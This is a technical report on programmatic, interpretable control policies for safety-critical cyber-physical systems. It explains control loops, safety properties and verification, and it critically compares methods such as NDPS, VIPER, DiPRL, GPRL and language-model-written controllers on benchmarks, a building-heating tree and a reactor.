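# Programmatic interpretable policies for safety-critical cyber-physical systems

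## What are programmatic policies and cyber-physical systems?

A programmatic policy is a control rule that a computer finds by learning or search and expresses as a program in a restricted, readable language. The program may be a chain of if-then tests, a formula, or a mixture of the two. Most learned controllers are instead neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands of weights that a reader can't interpret individually. Researchers write policies as programs so that engineers can read them and software can prove properties of them. Both aims matter most where a wrong action can break equipment or injure someone, as in a car, drone, heated building or chemical plant.

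All of these are cyber-physical systems. NIST's *cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, takes its definition from an international standard. It defines a cyber-physical system as one that integrates computation with physical processes and whose behaviour depends on both parts. A braking program may therefore be safe in an empty van but unsafe in a loaded one, even though its code is the same. Engineers call the physical process the plant and distinguish it from the controller, the software that acts on it.

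### The control loop

In the familiar case of cruise control, the controller measures the car's speed and adjusts the throttle to hold a constant speed as the slope of the road changes (Murray and Åström, 2019, *Cruise control*). It repeats a fixed control cycle in which it reads the speed sensor, computes a throttle setting, applies it, and waits for the next cycle. Between readings, the car continues under the last setting. A control textbook from Pearson uses the term "closed-loop control" only for controllers that measure the output they control and use the measurement to choose the next action. A toaster on a timer is open-loop because it does not check the bread. In this report, "closed loop" means the controller and plant together, each acting on the other in every cycle.

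Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions, has its own words for the same loop. In the account that Verma (2021), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, gives, a learner observes the state of its environment, takes an action, observes how the state changed and from time to time receives a reward. The state consists of the quantities that determine what the plant does next, here the car's speed and the slope under it. The action is the throttle setting. The reward is a number that scores a step, for instance minus the square of the speed error. A policy is the function from states to actions, and learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total

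R(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ],

where Rᵢ is the reward at step i and the constant γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

A cruise controller has no sensor for the slope of the road, so it observes only part of the state. This is common, so *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali et al., 2018) defines a policy on the whole history of observations and actions. If a car has run slow for ten seconds at a throttle that is usually enough, it is probably on a hill, and a policy with some memory can respond to that.

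### One rule in three forms

Take the cruise controller's job and write it down in different ways. Let e be the target speed minus the measured speed, in metres per second, and let the throttle run from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The thresholds below are invented for illustration. A decision-tree policy, which picks an action by threshold tests on single variables, could be this:

```
if e > 2:         throttle = 0.8
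else if e > 0:    throttle = 0.4
else:             throttle = 0
```

This policy has two tests and three end points, or leaves. A reader can list every action it can take and see at once that the throttle never opens while the car is above its target speed. Its weakness is also easy to see. On a hill that needs a throttle of 0.6, the car slows until it is 2 m/s below its target speed, and from then on the throttle switches back and forth between 0.4 and 0.8.

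The usual engineering answer is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula, which adds up three terms: one for the present error, one for the error accumulated so far (s) and one for how fast the error is changing (d). Here it has a switch in front:

```
if e < -1:    throttle = 0
else:         throttle = 0.5*e + 0.1*s + k*d    (cut off at 0 and 1)
```

The gains 0.5 and 0.1 come from *Cruise control design example (as a nonlinear I/O system)* in the documentation of python-control, an open-source library. The example omits the derivative term (k = 0). The accumulated error s serves as memory. On a hill, it grows until the throttle is open far enough to hold the set speed. A reader can also work out from the arithmetic why the switch is there. After a long climb, s may be 8. If the car then passes the crest and runs 1.2 m/s too fast, the formula alone still gives −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, which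 would keep the throttle open, so the switch closes it.

Learned programs can take this form. Verma and colleagues give an example that controls acceleration in a car-racing simulator. It targets one engine speed when the car is almost exactly on the centre line of the track and a slightly lower one otherwise, with the same three gains in both branches. Anyone reading the program can confirm that it uses two of the 29 available sensors.

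A neural network could instead compute the throttle from e and s with a single layer of 16 units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by two weights, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the 16 results plus one more constant, which makes 65 numbers in total. Anyone can compute the throttle for a given e and s, and even plot it, because there are only two inputs. But nobody can tell from any single one of the 65 numbers whether, for example, the throttle ever opens when the car is too fast. In principle the network is also an if-then program with a linear formula in every branch, since each unit is either on or off. Sixteen units can produce as many as 137 branches. The network that Verma and colleagues trained for the racing car has three layers of 600 units each, and writing it out as an if-then program would not help a human reader.

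The program therefore differs from the network because someone chose a policy language that limits which constructs it may contain. In the racing example, a policy is either a PID controller or an if-then-else statement. The statement's condition compares weighted sums of sensor readings with zero, and each branch is itself a policy. Such a grammar allows programs with thousands of branches, so researchers usually limit program size as well.

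### What "safe" can mean

Safety must hold on every run, so a high average reward does not establish it. Researchers mostly try to prove a few kinds of properties about a closed loop. A safety property, in the narrow sense, requires that the system never enter a bad state, such as a speed above 33 m/s. A reach property requires that the system get to a goal, normally within a time limit. For example, the speed must be within 1 m/s of the target within 20 seconds. A reach-avoid property requires both, as when a drone must reach its landing pad without hitting anything.

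Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of the field, set out the notation for this. In temporal logic, a logic with operators for time, □ stands for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", and a variant called signal temporal logic attaches time intervals and numerical thresholds. The cruise-control examples become

□ (speed ≤ 33)  and  ◇[0, 20] (|e| ≤ 1).

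A specification can require that the system reach the goal and always avoid the bad states, or only that it avoid them until it reaches the goal. The weaker version may be enough for a drone that switches off its motors after landing, but it is not enough for a car, which is still moving when it reaches the target speed.

Time limits also affect which claims a test can refute. One run in which the car reaches 34 m/s refutes the claim that it always obeys the speed limit. No finite run can refute the claim that the car eventually reaches its target speed, because it might still do so later. If that claim includes a 20-second deadline, a single run that misses the deadline refutes it. The number of steps or length of time that a claim covers is called its horizon. A claim that something never happens within a horizon of 200 steps is much weaker than a claim that it never happens at all.

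### The four parts of a safety claim

Manganaris and colleagues frame verification as one question: whether, from every initial state in a given set, a controller in a given environment produces only behaviour that meets the specification. A safety claim thus rests on four things:

1. the policy;
2. the model of the plant;
3. the set of start states;
4. the property, with its horizon.

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a teaching example that holds all of them in a single formula. A car at position x with speed v approaches a stop sign at position m. Its brakes slow it at rate b, its engine accelerates it at rate A, and the controller makes a new choice after ε seconds at the latest. The start states are those from which the car can still stop in time, v² ≤ 2b(m − x). The model consists of the equations of motion,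 x′ = v and v′ = a, and rules out reversing. The policy may brake whenever it likes, but may accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

The property is x ≤ m after any number of control cycles, which is an unlimited horizon.

The condition for accelerating follows from the distance the car needs to stop. During one cycle of acceleration the car covers vε + Aε²/2 and reaches speed v + Aε, from which it needs a further (v + Aε)²/2b to stop. The sum of these distances must not exceed m − x, the distance to the sign. Multiplying both sides by 2b gives the condition. At 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and a cycle of half a second, the car may accelerate only if the sign is at least 17.35 metres away, although it could stop within 10 metres by braking at once. If the cycle lasts one second, the minimum distance rises to 25.4 metres.

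If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 3 m/s², a car that accelerates at exactly 17.35 metres from the sign, as the policy permits, stops about 8 metres past it. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a car with better brakes. Fulton and colleagues make the general point that if the equations do not capture the real car's behaviour, the constraint derived from them is wrong.

### Simple benchmarks and real machines

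Research on programmatic policies relies heavily on a few small simulated tasks, often called simple control benchmarks. The best known are in Gymnasium, a software library of such tasks. In *Cart Pole*, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. In *Mountain Car*, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb the right-hand side. In *Pendulum*, a controller applies torque to swing a hanging rod upright and hold it there.

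| Task | State variables | Actions | Start states | Failure or goal | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | position and velocity of the cart, angle and angular velocity of the pole | push left or right | each variable within ±0.05 | failure: pole beyond ±12° or cart beyond ±2.4 | 500 |
| MountainCar | position, velocity | push left, push right or neither | position −0.6 to −0.4, at rest | goal: position of 0.5 or more | 200 |
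| Pendulum | angle, angular velocity | torque from −2 to 2 | any angle, angular velocity from −1 to 1 | neither | 200 |

They are simple in a precise sense. Each has between two and four state variables, the controller receives them without noise, and the equations are known exactly because the simulator's code is the plant. For MountainCar the model, apart from the limits at the edges, fits on two lines:

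new velocity = velocity + 0.001 × (action − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3 × position)
new position = position + new velocity

where the action is 0, 1 or 2. Three of the four parts of a safety claim are thus nearly ready-made, which goes a long way to explain the popularity of these tasks among people who want to prove things. The fit is not perfect. CartPole comes with a safety property and MountainCar with a reach property, but Pendulum has no forbidden state at all, so anyone who claims to have proved it safe has first had to invent one. A good benchmark score is no substitute for a proof either. Gymnasium sets the pass mark for CartPole at an average reward of 475 out of 500, and a policy that drops the pole almost immediately in one run out of twenty still reaches it.

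Drones, cars and reactors add several difficulties, including the size of their models. Fulton and colleagues put a typical model of a car or quadcopter at 10 to 15 differential equations. They also name three assumptions that proofs about physical systems usually make and that fail on real autonomous machines. The first is that the controller knows where the relevant objects are, whereas a real car has to find the stop sign in a camera image. The second is that there is a model of how every other agent may behave, and the third is that the equations of motion are accurate enough.

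*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) identifies delays of unknown length in sensors and actuators as another challenge. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a good simulator rarely exists, that real systems behave randomly and change over time, and that running them is slow or expensive. The number of variables is only part of the difficulty. *An empirical investigation* includes a one-dimensional thermostat among its real-world tasks, and a thermostat with a delayed sensor in a draughty house lacks most of what makes CartPole convenient.

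### Readable is one claim, provable another

A policy can be interpretable without being formally verifiable, or the reverse, so Verma is right to list "hard to interpret" and "hard to formally verify" as separate drawbacks of neural networks. Papers on programmatic policies tend to claim both qualities together, and it is easy to take one as evidence of the other.

A well-known rule for MountainCar is to push left if the car is moving left and push right otherwise. The rule is simple enough for a child to follow, but nobody can tell just by reading it whether it brings the car to the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start position. That depends on the two equations for the car's motion, and checking all the start positions at once takes a computation. If the shape of the valley were unknown, the rule would be just as readable, but there would be no complete model to prove it against.

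A controller can also be verified without being interpretable. Manganaris and colleagues describe tools that verify neural controllers in closed loop, many of them by reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system can enter. One early study of a different kind checked a network flying a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor with a laser range sensor, and nobody had to understand the network to do so. So far these methods have worked mainly on small simulated systems. A small program is easier to verify because it has fewer branches to follow, but this practical advantage has to be shown case by case.

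The evidence for interpretability also differs in kind from the evidence for verifiability. Verma and colleagues call interpretability "a qualitative metric" that experiments cannot easily demonstrate, and they argue that their own programs are interpretable because they are short and written in a readable language. They support verifiability with proofs. One proof shows that, for sensor readings within stated ranges, the racing program's acceleration command stays between −54.53 and 53.03. They concede that this bound is not very useful in the simulator, which cuts commands off at fixed limits. The proof does not show that the car stays on the track, because it covers only the policy and a property of its output, without equations for the car or start states.

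## How is a policy that is a program found?

Engineers train a neural network by repeatedly making small changes to its weights in the direction that raises the reward. This gradient method works because a small change in a weight causes a small change in behaviour. Programs mostly lack this property. If the threshold in the cruise-control tree moves from 2 to 2.1, the throttle stays the same unless the car's speed error lies between those two values, so the slope that a gradient method would follow is zero almost everywhere. A program also can't change gradually from testing the cart's position to testing the pole's angle, because there is no test halfway between them.

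Trying every program is also infeasible. A full decision tree with six levels has 63 tests and 64 leaves. CartPole has four variables and two actions, so there are 4⁶³ × 2⁶⁴ such trees, or about 10⁵⁷, not counting the choice of thresholds. The thresholds matter as much as the structure, because a good structure with bad thresholds scores badly and a search may discard it.

### Searching near a neural network

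Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), the 2018 method of Verma and colleagues, starts from a policy language and a sketch. The sketch is a grammar, such as the racing car's mix of PID controllers and if-then-else statements, that fixes the outline of the program and leaves its conditions and constants open. Deep reinforcement learning then trains a neural network to drive, and this network, the oracle, acts as a teacher. The search looks for a program within the sketch that minimises the distance

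d = Σ ‖program(h) − oracle(h)‖,

summed over a collection of recorded sensor histories h. Distance is an easier target than reward because it grades every single action, while the reward only grades a whole lap. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The oracle drives a lap, and the software records the sensor readings and actions.
2. The software builds a pool of programs that imitate the oracle well, and starts from the one with the highest reward.
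3. It lists programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tunes the constants of each. For the tuning it uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials to choose the next one.
4. The best of these programs drives a lap. The oracle then labels the situations that the program got into with the actions it would have taken there, and these join the collection.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reward stops improving.

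Step 4 deals with a problem common to all imitation learning. A program that steers slightly differently from its teacher soon reaches places the teacher never goes, such as the edge of the track, where it has no example to follow.

Verma and colleagues tested the method in TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator, with a limit of twelve hours per search. They also removed its components one at a time. These were the lap times in minutes and seconds:

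| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 track | Aalborg track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (the oracle) | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| NDPS without the oracle | 2:07.09 | no finisher |
| NDPS without step 4 | no finisher | no finisher |
| NDPS without the sketch | no finisher | no finisher |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. Branching, the feature that makes it look like a program, saved 0.04 seconds on the easier track and six seconds on the harder one. Most of the driving skill came from the PID formula, which a person had written into the sketch.

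The program drove more slowly than the networks but was more robust. It completed four tracks it had not trained on, while the networks crashed on all four after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. When the two sensors that the program relies on failed half the time, it covered 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network. The program's steering also varied far less.

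Verma and colleagues also proved that the program's acceleration command changes smoothly. If the engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total over six steps, the command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The program is short enough to check this by hand. Its gains are 3.97 on the present error, 0.01 on the sum of the last five errors and 48.79 on the latest change in engine speed. The engine-speed change term can shift the command by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.29, and the present-error term by 0.02. Switching between the two branches moves the target speed by 0.04, which adds 0.16, for a total of about 0.48. Like the output bounds, this result covers only the controller.

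NDPS needs a simulator, an oracle and an expert who can write the sketch. Even on CartPole, its best program averaged only 183 steps out of 200, below both the pass mark of 195 and the network's 197.5.

Another drawback of a fixed oracle is that the best network may drive in a way that no short program can copy. PROPEL (Verma, Le, Yue and Chaudhuri, 2019) instead keeps updating the oracle. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes PROPEL as alternating between two steps. Gradient updates first improve the policy in a larger space than that of the programs alone. A projection step then uses program synthesis and imitation to find a program in the policy language that behaves like the improved policy. This keeps the oracle close to what the language can express, but every round requires another program search.

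### Copying a network into a decision tree

Decision trees have an advantage over PID sketches because fast algorithms for fitting a tree to labelled examples have existed for decades. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which turns the control problem into such a fitting problem. VIPER builds on DAGGER, an imitation algorithm that collects examples from the states the student policy visits, and also weights each state by how harmful a mistake there would be.

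The weight comes from the oracle's own estimates of future reward. Let V(s) be the total reward that the oracle expects from state s, and Q(s, a) the total if it takes action a once and then continues as usual. The weight is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

with the minimum taken over all actions a. Suppose that a CartPole run has 300 steps left, each worth one point. If the pole is upright, a push in the wrong direction costs almost nothing, because the oracle recovers from it on the next step. If the pole is about to pass the failure angle, the wrong push forfeits all 300 points, and so the second state weighs far more than the first.

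The oracle controls the plant in the first round, and the current tree controls it in each later round. In every round, the oracle labels the visited states with the right actions, and the algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier ones. It then samples a new training set from them, selecting each state with probability proportional to its weight, and fits a new tree to that set. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

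Bastani and colleagues use a small constructed example to show why counting errors is not enough. In it, a policy that agrees with the oracle at nearly every step gets no reward because its rare error comes at the one state that matters, while another that disagrees at a large share of the steps gets almost the maximum reward. They also prove that if the student is accurate in the critical states, its loss relative to the oracle over T steps grows at most in proportion to T, while the older bound for DAGGER can grow with T². The proof assumes a convex training problem, but fitting a tree isn't one, so for VIPER itself the weighting is a well-motivated heuristic.

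The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth the size of DAGGER's. They matched the oracle's score on CartPole and on two versions of the video game Pong. Bastani and colleagues then verified properties of the trees. A solver can easily handle a tree with several hundred nodes, but most people would find one tedious to read.

Later comparisons are less favorable to VIPER. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAGGER's but not the best available for their size. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) points out that VIPER's perfect CartPole score came from an older version of the task, with 200 steps instead of 500 and less randomness. On the newer version, it reports VIPER scores of 457 with trees of depth 5 and 480 with depth 8, and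 cites another group's score of 367. A method close to plain DAGGER scored 476 at depth 8, so VIPER's weighting helped little there. The 2026 paper on DiPRL, discussed below, reports a perfect 500 for VIPER with depth-6 trees. These scattered results suggest that the training setup matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

### Training the program directly

Both NDPS and VIPER copy a neural network's policy into a program and lose whatever the program cannot reproduce. SYMPOL, the method in *Mitigating Information Loss*, avoids this copying by optimising a decision tree directly during reinforcement learning. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) does the same for programs in an if-then-else language.

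Replacing a program's hard tests with soft ones gives it a gradient. A soft test assigns the "if" branch a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the value that the hard test would compare with zero. In the cruise-control tree, z is the speed error minus 2. At an error of exactly 2 m/s, each branch has probability one half, and the average throttle is 0.6, midway between 0.8 and 0.4. A small change in the threshold now causes a small change in the average throttle, so gradient training is possible.

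The structure also needs softening. In DiPRL's language, a program is a chain of tests, each of which either triggers an action or passes control to the next test, so its structure depends only on the chain's length. The learner keeps a probability for each length up to six and trains the mixture, but must end with a single hard program.

Converting a soft policy into a hard program can undo what training achieved. On a hill that needs a throttle of 0.6, the soft cruise controller can hold its speed on average, while the hard one switches between 0.4 and 0.8. Hu and colleagues report such drops in performance in π-PRL, a 2022 predecessor of their method. On a task where a simulated runner must clear hurdles, π-PRL's soft policy averaged a reward of 250. The hard program extracted from it averaged −849, and further training raised this only to −444.

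DiPRL's remedy is to make the program harden gradually during training. It measures indecision about the structure by the entropy

H = −Σ p(d) log p(d),

where p(d) is the probability of a chain of length d. H is zero when one length has all the probability. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty of α(H − H₀), where H₀ is a small target. The factor α rises while H is above the target and falls once H is below it, so the learner can explore first and commit later. Hu and colleagues prove that the probability discarded in the final conversion is never larger than H.

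The bound covers only the structure, and the soft tests inside it are a separate source of loss. On the hurdle task, π-PRL had already settled on a structure before the conversion, with an entropy of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet its performance still collapsed. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the hard thresholds and to unstable actions. DiPRL reached 724 on the same task, but the entropy argument cannot fully explain why.

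On five tasks with a finite list of actions, Hu and colleagues compared DiPRL with VIPER and with a network trained by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. The scores are averages over three training runs, and higher is better:

| Task | PPO network | VIPER tree | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −62.6 | −67.8 | −79.9 |
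| MountainCar | −98.6 | −97.1 | −110.8 |
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door) | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| LunarLander (land a small spacecraft) | 283 | 164 | 260 |

Copying still wins on the two older control tasks, and direct training wins clearly on the two harder ones. The method needs a simulator and a policy language but no oracle. Its programs are short, with an average depth between 1.7 and 4.7 depending on the task. One that gets full marks on CartPole has a single test:

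```
if −0.16 − 0.31·x − 2.1·v − 6.6·θ − 2.3·ω > 0:  push left
else:                                           push right
```

Here x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The test uses all four variables at once, so the program is shorter than a decision tree but each line takes more thought to understand. Hu and colleagues leave open whether people find such programs easier to understand. They also note that a language without loops or any notion of time may limit the learner to a readable but inferior policy.

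### Evolving formulas from logged data

All these methods run unfinished policies in a simulator. The operator of a gas turbine often has no good simulator and can't allow experiments on the machine, but does have years of recorded data. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) presents GPRL, a method designed for this situation.

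GPRL first trains neural networks on the log to predict the next state and reward from the present state and action. These networks simulate the plant. Starting from a population of up to 1,000 random formulas, GPRL tests formulas on this model over 1,000 generations. It swaps parts between the better formulas, slightly shifts the constants in some, and simplifies others, for example by replacing 2 + 3 with 5. New random formulas make up 30% of each generation to keep the population from converging too early. For CartPole, with 1,000 start states and 100 steps from each, the search takes roughly 10¹¹ simulated steps, more than any real plant could provide.

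Every formula also has a complexity score. A variable, a constant or an addition counts 1, a division 2, and an if-statement 5. GPRL returns the best formula at each level of complexity, and an engineer can choose among them. For MountainCar, the simplest formula scores 1, while the neural policy scores 1,581. The formula sets the force equal to the car's velocity, which pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. The car always reached the top of the hill with this formula, though more slowly than with longer ones.

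Another test used a simulated industrial process with delays, noise and hidden variables, where the policy could use the last 30 readings of six quantities. The neural policy generally did better than the formulas on the learned model, but formulas of complexity 11 and above beat it on the actual simulator. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to exploit errors in the model, which a short formula has less freedom to do. This test was also run in software, but learning from a log suits real plants too, such as the reactor in the next section.

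Hein and colleagues used the same evolutionary search to imitate the neural policy. This worked on MountainCar but failed completely on the industrial process, and they conclude that imitation is the wrong approach. The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion, because their imitator learned only from states the network had visited. The same limitation kept NDPS from finishing a lap when Verma and colleagues removed step 4. A fair test would also have trained the formulas on states they reached when controlling the system.

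### Programs written by language models

Since 2025, several groups have used a large language model to search for the program's structure. This removes the need for a hand-made policy language, because the model writes ordinary Python and was trained on a great deal of control code. It is less good at choosing numerical values, such as a gain of 9.4 rather than 6.

Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, use a language model to write the program and a separate search to tune its numbers. A small open model with 7 billion parameters receives two of the best programs so far and writes an improved one. The software then replaces every number in the new program with a placeholder and tries 100 sets of values in simulation, keeping a random change whenever it scores better. The tuned program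 goes into a database that supplies the next prompts. With the same computing time, tuning raised the score on all five simulated tasks. The gain was small for swinging up a pendulum (from 533 to 591 out of 1,000) and large for a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables (from 34 to 153).

All the best programs have fewer than 35 lines, but they are not always clear. The program for catching a ball in a cup twice tests whether an absolute value exceeds a negative number, which is always true. Its variable names are also misleading. They label three of its eight inputs as the ball's position and the other five as the cup's, although the task is two-dimensional and each position has only two coordinates. The program for one four-legged robot adds random noise to every action. An engineer who trusted the comments would misunderstand these controllers, but a careful reader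 can find the faults, which isn't possible with a network.

In *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the language model, GPT-4o (2024), also chooses the constants. The paper compares three ways of prompting it on LunarLander. With about 45 calls to the model, prompts containing only earlier programs and their scores led to average rewards below 10. Adding statistics on each flight, descriptions of its failures and hints about the task raised the average to 67. A longer run of 200 calls produced a 59-line program that uses different rules for braking and correcting tilt at high, middle and low altitude.

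That program succeeded in 70% of flights, against 60% for a PPO network, and Guo and colleagues present this as an advantage for safety-critical use. The evidence is thin, because the program's average reward was lower (144 against 214), they report no measure of spread for the 70%, and the search scored each candidate on ten flights. If the success rates also come from ten flights, the program landed successfully only one more time than the network. The PPO network was also a weak baseline, since Hu and colleagues' PPO averaged 283 on a slightly older version of the task after four times as much training.

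Ahmed and colleagues published the most ambitious of these systems in September 2026. In it, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a complete controller for a video game, sees a record of how the controller played, and revises it, up to 20 times. In Pong, one early controller moved the paddle towards the ball's present position and kept arriving late. The revision aimed at where the ball would be five steps later, and the score rose from −8 to +18. In 72% of all episodes, though, the score was below the best that the run had already reached, so the software has to keep a copy of the best program. The final controllers had far less practice than PPO networks trained for 20 million steps, yet beat them on three of six games. However, this comparison uses best single episodes, so it doesn't show the worst-case performance that a safety case needs.

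For simulated robots, Claude Opus 4.8 writes only a list of features, such as body posture or a sine wave for the rhythm of a gait. A random search then fits a matrix of weights that turns the features into motor commands. A simulated cheetah controlled this way ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. A simulated humanoid scored a respectable 473 points despite ending slightly behind its starting point, because the task also rewards staying upright. Each feature has a plain meaning, but the matrix makes the policy harder to read because every motor command is a weighted sum of all the features, much like a single layer of a neural network.

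Keeping a program's structure separate from its constants matters for real machines because changing only the constants can sometimes adapt the program to different physics. Ahmed and colleagues changed the physics of the game Flappy Bird in eight ways after the program was finished. Three controllers still worked without changes under stronger gravity, drag and a narrower gap. A controller failed in five cases, and new constants alone restored full play in three of them. When gravity pointed upwards, no choice of constants was enough, and the program's structure would have had to change.

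### A richer language makes proofs harder

The choice of policy language limits both how well a program can perform and what anyone can prove about it. Deeper trees scored higher on CartPole, and the programs in *Code to Control* use sine waves and weighted sums to control robots that a few threshold tests could not. But a larger language helps only if the search can find good programs in it. Without its sketch, NDPS had more programs to choose from but found none that finished a lap.

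Proofs are easiest for policies written in the simplest languages. A tree that tests one variable at a time divides the state space into boxes, with one fixed action in each. Tests on weighted sums, as in DiPRL, divide it along slanted planes, so the pieces still have flat sides. If the plant is also linear in each piece, the closed loop becomes a set of linear inequalities that standard solvers can check, which is the approach Bastani and colleagues use. A sine or a product of two variables takes the problem outside linear arithmetic. Memory adds variables to the proof. A proof about the racing program has to track the last five engine speeds as well as the current one, and a formula for Hein and colleagues' industrial process can use 180 past readings. If the controller includes random noise, as the program for the four-legged robot does, a proof has to cover every value the noise can take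 or give only a probability of failure.

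## How far have they come in buildings, factories and process plants?

Industry is a natural place to start using programmatic policies because its controllers are already programs. Most run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that drives motors, valves and heaters. Engineers call its control cycle a scan, and timers and counters keep their values between scans. The international standard IEC 61131-3 defines the programming languages. One of them, Structured Text, resembles Pascal, so a decision tree or a formula needs little translation. But manufacturers have their own dialects. *AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers have to relearn syntax and library functions when they move between Siemens controllers and others.

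The processes are also slow. The building controller discussed below acts every 15 minutes, whereas a controller for a simulated cart-pole may act 40 times a second. The variables already have names and sensors, and according to *Trace2ST* (Chang and Khan, 2026), the plant's data archive typically stores every controller input and output once a second. Engineers are used to short formulas too. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers had a PID structure.

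### A decision tree that heats a building

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) begins with a common kind of learned heating controller. A neural network learns from a building's records how the room temperature responds to the weather and the heating. At each step, an optimiser tries 1,000 random sequences of temperature settings on this model and applies the first setting of the best one. The controller's choices were erratic. At one moment of a simulated day, with the weather fixed, its chances of choosing 15 °C and 22 °C were each above 10%.

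The replacement is a decision tree. An and colleagues ran the optimiser repeatedly on many situations, kept the most frequent result for each, and fitted the tree to these examples. A situation consists of the room temperature, four weather readings and the number of people present. Covering all combinations even coarsely would have taken about 444 hours of computing, so they took situations from the historical records and added a little noise. A hundred examples, which took 28 minutes to generate, were enough for the tree to reach its best performance.

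They call a room safe if its temperature is in the comfort range, which in winter is 20 to 23.5 °C. A tree passes verification if it meets three criteria:

1. From a comfortable state, the room stays comfortable with at least the probability that the building manager demands.
2. If the room is too warm, the tree chooses a setting below the room temperature.
3. If the room is too cold, the tree chooses a setting above the room temperature.

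The software can check the second and third criteria without simulation, because the threshold tests on the path to a leaf define which situations the leaf handles. Suppose the path requires a room temperature of at most 19 °C. The leaf then handles only cold rooms, and the software has to check only the leaf's setting. If that setting is 17 °C, a room at 18 °C would get no heat, so the software replaces the setting with the middle of the comfort range, without retraining.

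An and colleagues did this for a simulated five-zone building in two American cities in January. They measured energy savings against the building's default rules. CLUE is the best earlier learned controller they compared with.

| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves in the tree | 599 | 1,646 |
| Leaves corrected under criterion 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves corrected under criterion 3 | 0 | 88 |
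| Estimated probability for criterion 1 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Monthly saving, tree | 149.6 kWh | 71.8 kWh |
| Monthly saving, CLUE | 129.6 kWh | 32.5 kWh |

The 88 corrections in Tucson are the best argument for the method. About one leaf in nineteen responded to a cold room with too low a setting, which an average score could easily have hidden. The zeros for warm rooms are weaker evidence, since the highest heating setting the system accepts, 23 °C, is below the top of the comfort range. The check may also have a gap, because the published algorithm examines only leaves whose whole box lies outside the comfort range and so would miss a leaf that handles rooms from 19 to 21 °C.

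Even a complete check of the tree's leaves verifies only the controller's response. It shows that the tree outputs a heating command when a room is cold, but not that the room will warm up, since the check would pass even if the boiler were broken.

Criterion 1 does concern the closed loop, but An and colleagues check it by sampling. They draw comfortable states, let the tree choose a setting, and count how often the learned model predicts a comfortable temperature 15 minutes later. They argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking any number of steps. That is true if no comfortable state ever leads to an uncomfortable one, but a 95% probability of staying comfortable applies only to a single step. If failures were independent, a room would stay comfortable through all 56 steps of a 14-hour day only about 6% of the time. Real failures probably cluster in certain weather, so the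 true figure could be much higher.

The paper reports that the tree saves 68.4% more energy than CLUE and improves comfort by 14.8%, both averaged over the cities. The tree's energy saving was about 15% larger than CLUE's in Pittsburgh and 121% larger in Tucson, where CLUE saved little. These differences amount to an extra 20 and 39 kWh a month, respectively. The tree also needs only 0.2 milliseconds per decision, against 326 for CLUE, so it can run on a cheap building computer. But with 1,646 leaves, it is too large for anyone to read in full. Performance levelled off at 100 examples, and a tree fitted to that many can have at most 100 leaves, so a far smaller tree might have done as well.

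### A formula for a chemical reactor

A Chylla-Haase reactor is a stirred tank in which a raw material (monomer) turns into a polymer. The controller has to warm the tank at the start and cool it later as the reaction gives off heat, because too high a temperature can spoil the product. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (Hein and Labisch, 2021) applied GPRL, the evolutionary search for formulas, to a simulated reactor that Siemens supplies as a template for real applications.

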